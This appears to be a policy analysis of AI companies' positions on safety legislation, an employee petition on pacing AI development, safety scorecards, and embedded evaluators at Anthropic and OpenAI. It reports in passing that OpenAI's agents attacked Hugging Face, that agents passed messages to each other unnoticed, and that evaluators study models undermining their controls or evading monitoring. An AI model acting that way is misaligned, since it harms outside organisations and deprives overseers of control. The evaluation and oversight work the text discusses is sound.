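OpenAI's leaders publicly opposed SB 1047, a California safety bill, in 2024, but the company has since supported several state bills. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, published in September 2026, Lehane (2026) listed California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, a transparency bill, among those OpenAI had supported. He also announced support for four more California bills, two of which concern audits. SB 813 would set up a way to designate independent organisations that assess AI risks, and AB 1405 would set requirements for AI auditors.

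All four bills had already passed the legislature. An endorsement could still influence the governor, who had yet to sign them, but it was too late to win votes and carried little risk. Supporting an audit bill while it was still short of votes would have been better evidence. The RAISE Act shows the problem more clearly. OpenAI counts it among the laws it supported, but money from OpenAI's president helped a group attack the man who co-wrote the act.

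Lehane admits that OpenAI had previously declined to endorse some of the bills and says a recent jump in capabilities changed its view. That is plausible, since OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July. Employees told Curi that they had also helped push the company away from resisting regulation. The politics had also changed. Days before the announcement, Axios' *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds* (2026) reported that OpenAI had hired three people to work on state policy as both parties took up AI bills.

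One of Lehane's proposals is more convincing than the endorsements. OpenAI wants the law to require developers to promptly notify any organisation whose systems their models break into during testing. OpenAI would have been among the first companies to fall under such a rule, and it had recently had an embarrassing incident of that kind.

### The bill Anthropic circulated

On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices, which made the company's position look more complicated. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Draft AI Safety Bill Pitched to Congress* (2026) summarises the terms. Independent evaluators would examine developers and their most capable models, and would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department. Developers could pay the evaluators, provided the payment didn't depend on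 the results.

Safety advocates objected that the draft would make a dangerous model harder to stop. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) compares the draft unfavourably with the FRONTIER Act, which two House members had introduced in July. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, answered the critics point by point in a statement quoted at length in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

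| Subject | Anthropic's draft | Objection | Cimino's answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Evaluators | They certify themselves | They would compete to offer the cheapest and easiest audit | States should keep a role in setting standards |
| Blocking a model | The Commerce Department must persuade a federal court | The court must weigh the harm of blocking the model, but not of leaving it available | Courts should apply a meaningful standard, though not an impossible one |
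| Danger required | An imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | Too high | It copies California law, but is probably due for review |
| State laws | The bill overrides SB 53, RAISE and SB 315, and stops states from suspending a model over catastrophic risk | A court might lose powers it has today | Anthropic will rewrite this part |

The only firm promise was to rewrite the language on state laws, which Cimino called "not precise enough". Hashim adds that the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or define a safe model, so only Congress could tighten the rules later. But he says the draft has better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on companies' security, models that escape their test environments, and automated AI research.

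Anthropic had an understandable reason to want a judge between itself and the government, which had tried to cut it off from military contractors earlier in the year. But Mowshowitz argues that officials should be able to take a dangerous model down first and argue in court afterwards, because some mistakes with such models would be permanent. The requirement to count only the harms of blocking a model is hard to defend on either view, because a court can protect a developer from abuse and still consider the people the model might kill.

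Cimino's defence was that some members of Congress won't vote for a safety law unless it restrains the states, and that the draft didn't include everything Anthropic wanted. That may be realistic, but the company's private opening offer was still weaker than a bill already before Congress, while its chief executive was publicly calling for slower development. A company's private requests to lawmakers are better evidence of its priorities than an essay, because lawmakers may write them into law.

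In early December Amodei conceded more, writing that Anthropic shouldn't have presented the document as an apparently complete bill and that its limits on state law were too broad, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026). He promised to support internal risk assessments, compulsory tests and audits, employee-like access for evaluators, waiting periods to slow AI systems that improve themselves, and powers to delay unsafe models. He wrote that federal law should mainly set a minimum that states can exceed. Terry's *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (2026) reports that his proposals have been received coldly outside the company, but outsiders can now compare each bill Anthropic supports with that list.

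### The "Pacing the Frontier" petition

Developers' employees had made a joint demand of their own in July, about a week after the Hugging Face attack became public. Their petition, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), warns that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then become too fast for people to understand or control. It argues that competition keeps any one company or country from slowing down alone. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but doesn't yet ask anyone to slow down.

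A petition by AI staff had 1,134 signatures on July 28, according to Stan's *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (2026), and the petition's own page later listed 1,171. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed, so signing was safe for most employees of Anthropic and OpenAI. It was probably less comfortable at Meta, where Zuckerberg publicly opposed the idea the same day, although his own chief scientist signed, according to 虎嗅网's *AI行业超千人联名请愿，请求美国政府建立AI发展速度调控机制* (2026).

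Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the petition within a day. Endorsing it required almost nothing of them, because the petition calls for government action and leaves developers free to carry on in the meantime. One signatory, John Schulman, wrote that he would like them to start designing ways to slow down voluntarily, before the government gets involved.

OpenAI has taken a small step toward an agreed pace of development by publishing data on its pretraining loss. Developers can't agree on a pace unless they can check how fast the others are moving, and this data helps them check. Publishing it also slightly helps OpenAI's competitors, though people at Anthropic suspected it was a competitive tactic. In September OpenAI also said it should not pursue fully autonomous self-improvement until doing so is safe. It is still building AI systems that do research under human supervision, and it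 decides for itself how much supervision is enough.

Anthropic made a bigger sacrifice when it postponed its next training run by six weeks, because it slowed its own work without waiting for rivals to do the same. The postponement came four months after the petition, and nobody has shown that employees caused it. Amodei had signed the petition himself, so he may have needed little persuading.

### Why executives listen to researchers

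Very few people can do the most advanced AI research, and rivals are eager to hire them. Curi reports that the best can negotiate favourable vesting schedules and criticise company policy in public. An OpenAI investor told her that chief executives have to embrace safety and regulation to keep such people. Zhao Li, who studies corporate politics at New York University, told Mission Local that their talent is hard to replace and that they may agree with each other about safety. Agreement matters because losing a whole team hurts a company more than losing one researcher.

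As a hypothetical example of this power, suppose an executive's decision makes each of 20 important researchers 5 percentage points more likely to leave, and each departure costs the company $50 million in delays and replacement pay. The expected loss is $50 million, so the company would do better to drop a $25 million donation than to risk the departures. But if the researchers wanted the company to give up $5 billion by pausing its training, the expected loss from departures would have to be 100 times larger to match that cost.

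Employees should therefore win arguments about donations and endorsements more often than arguments about how fast to build. The record fits this fairly well. OpenAI changed its position on state bills, while Google signed its classified Pentagon deal a day after its staff asked it not to. The exception is when nearly all employees threaten to quit at once, as they did at OpenAI in 2023, which brought Altman back. In that case, the staff were defending the company's growth as well as its chief executive.

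### Credible, self-serving or unstable?

Staff pressure can make a mission more credible because employees know more than regulators and are hard to replace. At OpenAI, employees had enough influence to embarrass the president into keeping $25 million. But their influence depends on management tolerating it, and OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October may have made others more careful.

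A more cynical explanation is that companies now support regulation because they expect it anyway and want to shape it. Curi's sources close to the companies say roughly this. Lehane wants federal safety requirements to cover only the few laboratories building the most capable systems, which would spare start-ups but also impose similar costs on OpenAI's main rivals. Some critics of the petition suspected its leading signatories of trying to rewrite the rules of the race. Rules that companies support out of self-interest can still benefit the public. An audit is just as useful if the company that supported it hoped to slow down a competitor, but the company's support isn't good evidence of sincerity.

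Officials complain instead that companies oppose proposals and then support them. One source close to the Trump administration told Curi that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI as a leader on policy, though a White House official called the company an incredible partner. A company can hardly be faulted for changing position after its own agents have attacked another company. The bigger problem is for people who rely on the new positions, because OpenAI could change them again if the researchers who pushed for them leave or lose bargaining power.

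OpenAI's employees may lose their power to constrain the company fairly soon. Lehane writes that AI agents can already do some tasks that would take skilled researchers several days, and OpenAI aims to automate much more of their work. If it succeeds, its researchers will be easiest to replace just as the company faces its most dangerous decisions. A law passed before then would still bind OpenAI after its employees had lost that power.

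## Scorecards and outside evaluators

Employees can put pressure on a developer partly because they see what it does. Other people mostly have to rely on scorecards, which researchers compile from public documents, or on reports by evaluators the developer has let in. The researchers don't need the developer's permission, but they can see little more than it publishes. Evaluators see much more, but the developer sets the terms of their access.

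### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including to test their models, share information about risks and protect model weights from theft. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in 2024. The White House attached no penalties and set up no way to check what the companies did.

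Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators drawn from the commitments. They counted only what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%, and Apple lowest, at 13.3%.

One of the indicators concerns trust and safety teams, the staff who deal with abuse of a product. It went from promise to score like this:

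1. The companies promised to "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams", in a sentence that also covered safety research, privacy and children.
2. The researchers turned this into a test. A company had to name such a team, and its documents had to show that the team had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks.
3. They read each company's policies, reports and blog posts, and used the AI search engine Perplexity to look for documents they had missed.
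4. Two of them scored every company separately, and the whole group settled any disagreements.
5. Google and Inflection passed, because they had made trust and safety checks part of preparing a model for launch and had authorised their teams to block malicious users. The other 14 companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, got zero.

Wang and colleagues gave a zero here because they found no adequate document, which doesn't show that OpenAI's team was powerless. A point can also mislead. OpenAI got one for advancing AI safety research, although it disbanded its Superalignment team in 2024. The researchers couldn't count Jan Leike's complaint about computing power against OpenAI, because the company hadn't published it. They also gave credit for useful steps even when a company's other actions contradicted them. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child protection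 groups, though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

Some indicators were very easy to satisfy. All 16 companies reported what their models can do, which companies selling a product would do anyway. The average score for the commitment on watermarks, which help people recognise AI-generated pictures and sound, was 92%, largely because companies whose models produce neither passed automatically. Anthropic, whose models produced text, got four of its 24 points this way. The scores therefore don't show how much the companies did because of their promises. The researchers suggest that companies should report what they changed after making a commitment, which would be much more informative.

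The commitment to secure model weights had the lowest average score, which is 17% in the study's summary and 22.9% in its results section. The whole difference comes from Palantir, which has 0% in the text and 100% in the score table. The averages are therefore sensitive to a single company's score, though this commitment ranks last either way.

### The AI Safety Index

The fourth edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety policies, existential safety (preparation for AI that could escape human control), governance, and information sharing.

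The institute's staff collected evidence until June 3 from company documents, safety benchmarks, news reports and a 35-question survey. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese developer Z.ai answered the survey. xAI didn't, for the first time since the Index began. Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A to F. They include Stuart Russell of Berkeley, a co-author of the standard AI textbook, Robert Trager of Oxford, and Sneha Revanur, who founded the campaign group Encode. Each expert graded only domains in their own field and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the grades and kept the individual ones confidential.

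Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each, Meta with a D+ and xAI with an F. No company scored above a D+ on existential safety. Anthropic ranked first even though the panel criticised it, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening their commitments to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system had started to erode before governments had replaced it.

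The governance grade has four parts. One is whether a company's legal structure includes enforceable commitments that put safety above profit. The other three concern whistleblowing: how much of its policy the company publishes, how good the policy is, and how the company has treated people who spoke up. The grade therefore covers more than boards and shareholders. Anthropic's B partly reflects its trust, but also the fact that only it and OpenAI have published a whistleblowing policy. OpenAI got a C, Google DeepMind got a C-, and xAI failed. Meta's written policy was reasonable, but the panel marked the company down to a D+ for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

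On legal structure, the Future of Life Institute's winter 2025 edition gave graders several paragraphs about OpenAI's reorganisation but described Google DeepMind only as a for-profit company that is part of Google. Graders who relied on it wouldn't have learned about the ethics board that Google promised in 2014, or about DeepMind's failed attempt to become more independent.

The Index uses press reports, which reveal some things companies would rather not publish, but reporters and graders don't examine all companies equally closely. All five developers have pursued military work, yet the panel explicitly weighed it only for Anthropic, citing a reported link between Claude and a strike on a school in Minab that killed many civilians. Dario Amodei had said he didn't know how the military had used the system. Anthropic, which had refused some of the Pentagon's terms, got closer scrutiny on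 this point than companies that accepted them.

### SaferAI's ratings of safety policies

SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies risk management, looks only at what companies have promised in their safety policies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compares 12 of these policies with 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, measures and responds to risks, and who is in charge.

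Scores range from 0% for a criterion the policy doesn't mention to 100% for one it fulfils to the highest standard. Firm commitments score higher than phrases such as "may consider". One criterion is whether a company states the most risk it will accept, such as a number of deaths or an amount of economic damage. Every company scored below 25% on defining such limits, mostly because they used words like "severe" without saying how to measure them.

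The overall scores were low. Anthropic got 34%, OpenAI 33% and the median company 18%. A company that matched the best existing answer on each criterion would have scored 54%. This weakens any developer's claim that better commitments are impractical, since at least one competitor has already made each of them. But a company may have good reasons to avoid some of them. Under California's SB 53, a developer can be fined up to $1 million for breaking its own safety policy, so its lawyers may prefer a vague promise to an exact one.

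A developer may also fail to follow a good policy. xAI promised to publish test results but released Grok 4 without the usual report on the model. The company's draft policy set limits for dangerous abilities. According to Stelling and colleagues, Grok 4 exceeded the draft's limits on hacking in July 2025, and the final policy, published in August, left those limits out.

### Why the rankings differ

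| Developer | Wang and colleagues: White House commitments | Stelling and colleagues: safety policy | Future of Life Institute: overall | Future of Life Institute: governance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | C+ | B |
| OpenAI | 83.3% | 33% | C | C |
| Google DeepMind | 76.7% (all of Google) | 20% | C | C- |
| Meta | 66.7% | 21% | D+ | D+ |
| xAI | Did not sign | 16% | F | F |

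OpenAI leads Anthropic by one indicator in the White House study. The two scorers initially disagreed on 117 of the 480 decisions, or about seven per company, so that lead is too small to show that OpenAI did better. Google ranks above Microsoft if every indicator counts equally, but below it if every commitment does. SaferAI's one-point gaps between Anthropic and OpenAI, and between Meta and Google DeepMind, are just as small.

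Other differences are real. Meta does relatively well with SaferAI because its policy describes in detail how an attacker might use a model to cause a catastrophe, while Google DeepMind's relies more on phrases like "if deemed necessary". The Index also counts safety research and testing, where Google DeepMind is far ahead of Meta. SaferAI's score is therefore more useful for judging what Meta has promised, and the Index for judging what it does.

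The word "governance" is also confusing because SaferAI and the Index use it for different things. SaferAI checks a company's safety policy for things like audits, board supervision and a named person responsible for each risk, while the Index looks at legal structure and whistleblowing. SaferAI gives xAI 16% for governance and Google DeepMind only 12%, but the Index fails xAI and gives Google DeepMind a C-.

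The scorecards also cover different periods. SaferAI's 34% score is for Anthropic's May 2025 safety policy, which still contained the commitment to pause and which Anthropic has since replaced. The White House study stops at the end of 2024, before most of the events that would now lead people to doubt or trust these companies.

All three put Anthropic and OpenAI at the top, but their ratings are not independent. The Index takes its indicators for safety policies from SaferAI and uses evidence that SaferAI collected, although its own panel does the grading. All three also depend heavily on what companies publish, and Anthropic and OpenAI publish a lot.

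### What a missing document means

If two companies protected their model weights equally well but only one described its precautions in public, that company could score 67% or more for security in the White House study, while the other would score zero. The Index has a milder version of the same problem. One of its 37 indicators is whether a company answered the institute's survey. Another is whether it endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe, which is more a political position than a safety practice.

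A company's silence about a good practice is stronger evidence that it lacks the practice if companies that have it usually disclose it. A bug bounty, which pays outsiders to report faults, works only if outsiders know about it. A programme for catching disloyal employees may work better if the company says little. Suppose half of all companies have each kind of programme, and that 95% of those with a bounty advertise it but only 30% of those with an employee programme describe it. A company that says nothing about bounties and one that says nothing about disloyal employees would both score zero, but the first has a 5% chance of having a bounty, while the second has a 41% chance of having an employee programme.

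The Index's graders disagreed about how to judge the treatment of whistleblowers at DeepSeek, Z.ai and the French developer Mistral. Some found too little evidence to judge, while others pointed out that nobody had reported any retaliation. All three companies still received an F on governance. Their grades mean something different from Meta's low grade, which rests partly on documented cases of the company suppressing dissent.

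Rewarding disclosure is useful because a company that wants a better score has to publish documents that critics can then hold it to. The scores are misleading if readers treat them as measurements of safety. The Future of Life Institute admits that it can't verify what companies report and has to assume that official statements are true.

### Evaluators inside the companies

OpenAI has let independent groups test early versions of its models since GPT-4, but these groups usually saw a model shortly before its release. OpenAI told the Index that its own staff had been using a model widely for some time before outside testing finished. OpenAI's agents did their damage in July 2026 from inside the company, so testing only the finished product can come too late.

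Embedded evaluators are outside assessors with nearly the same access as an employee. METR tested a limited version of this in early 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR also reviewed part of an Anthropic report on the risks of automated research. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, it read five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version and got answers to more than two dozen questions. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to make the changes to the public report that its review anticipated.

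In September Amodei promised evaluators ongoing access like that of employees, and Altman promised the same. Anthropic started in October and OpenAI in November.

| | METR at Anthropic | Four assessors at OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Access | Similar to an employee's, for six people | Within a scope agreed with each assessor |
| Redaction | Anthropic can remove non-public information | OpenAI can remove confidential information |
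| Publication | Anthropic can't veto the conclusions | OpenAI can ask for a delay |
| End of the work | Anthropic can withdraw access | After four months for Apollo Research and six weeks for Transluce |
| Money | METR raises donations; Anthropic provides equipment and desks | OpenAI has offered earlier outside testers payment |
| Published | An assessment of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research | Plans and conditions from Apollo Research and Transluce |

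In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help criminals or competitors, so it shows the evidence to evaluators and lets them publish conclusions. It also works with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture, but they have less access than METR and more limited rights to publish. The French news site Clubic stressed the lack of a veto, saying in its headline that Anthropic couldn't silence the evaluators (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, 2026).

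METR's first assessment under this arrangement shows how much a company can hold back even without a veto. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. METR could still state its main conclusions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Without METR's right to disclose the redactions, readers would have thought they had seen all of its evidence. METR had reported almost no important redactions in the spring pilot. The new assessment covered how fast Anthropic's research is going, which is probably the subject its competitors most want to know about.

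The assessment still told outsiders something they couldn't have learned from public documents, or from a scorecard based on them. In August Anthropic had publicly reported that AI had sped up its research significantly, but not yet by "a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how METR compared this with the private version of the report, which gave a central estimate just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". Anthropic's public statement was true, but it made the speed-up sound smaller than the company's private figures did.

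OpenAI's arrangement is narrower. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months at OpenAI looking for signs that models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. They will examine whether training encourages this, whether tests can bring it out, whether it happens when OpenAI's staff use the models, and whether anyone could detect it in a model's reasoning (Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026)). Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that it will spend six weeks checking how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception and manipulation.

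These are useful questions, and Apollo Research has the right to explain publicly what it couldn't examine. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, points out that working within an agreed scope is not the employee-level access Altman promised on September 12. OpenAI instead presents the programme as fulfilling the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a newer set of voluntary pledges that includes working with independent evaluators. Mowshowitz thinks this claim is plausible and welcomes the programme because nobody forced OpenAI to start it. The difference in access matters because an evaluator with a fixed scope can find only the problems that somebody thought to include. Someone with an employee's access might have noticed the agents passing messages to each other in May.

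### How independent are the judges?

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people she was auditing would have to step aside, and Gyges doubts that METR's staff would meet that standard. He adds that METR has too few people and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has.

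The last objection is the most serious. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place in banks, but Anthropic can remove METR, which a bank can't do to its supervisors. METR needs access to do its work, and the more its reputation depends on that access, the more it has to lose by annoying its host. Working at both Anthropic and OpenAI helps a little, because METR could lose one host and keep working at the other. Removing METR would also hurt Anthropic's reputation, since people would notice and assume the worst. That risk deters Anthropic most when METR has found something dramatic. It does much less to prevent small restrictions, such as a slow answer or one more redaction, because no evaluator would resign over them.

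Social ties between evaluators and developers are hard to avoid, because few people know how to test the most advanced models, and most of them have worked with the developers or know people who do. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI. This experience helps evaluators know where to look, but they may find it awkward to accuse their friends. METR publicly corrected Anthropic's "factor of 2" figure, which is some evidence that it will embarrass a developer that hosts it, though the point was fairly mild. OpenAI's rules for its assessors include disclosure of conflicts and cool-off periods, which are meant to deal with people moving between evaluators and developers. Anthropic had no such barrier when it hired one of its own trustees.

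Money can create similar problems. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. The Index found that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had offered to pay outside testers, and counted this against the testers' independence. A fee agreed in advance does limited harm if the evaluator gets it whatever the report says, but an evaluator who hopes for another contract still has a reason to be lenient. Apollo Research and Transluce also offer tools for monitoring or analysing AI systems, and developers are obvious potential customers.

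Organisations that publish scorecards have less reason to please developers, but they have interests too. The Future of Life Institute wants stricter rules for AI, and low grades help it make that case. This could make its grades too harsh in general, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic would rank above Google DeepMind. SaferAI helped write the safety policy of G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, and then ranked it third of 12, above Meta and Google DeepMind. SaferAI disclosed this and published its reasons for all 780 scores, so readers can check whether it favoured G42. The marks given by individual graders for the Future of Life Institute's Index are secret, so readers can't check them in the same way.

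Even honest evaluators with good access need to know what they are supposed to judge. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers make specific safety claims, which evaluators then confirm or refute in public. A developer might claim that its monitoring would catch a model tampering with its own training. Evaluators could then try to get around the monitoring and publish the result. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access (EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026)). Other researchers can't repeat a test if the developer has redacted the data.

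Apollo Research also warns that embedded evaluation may achieve little if developers give the findings little weight in their decisions. OpenAI's safety committee has the power to stop a model, but none of the evaluators at Anthropic or OpenAI is known to have it. A law could at least require developers to accept evaluators. Illinois's SB 315 requires independent audits, so a developer it covers can't end outside scrutiny just because it dislikes a report.
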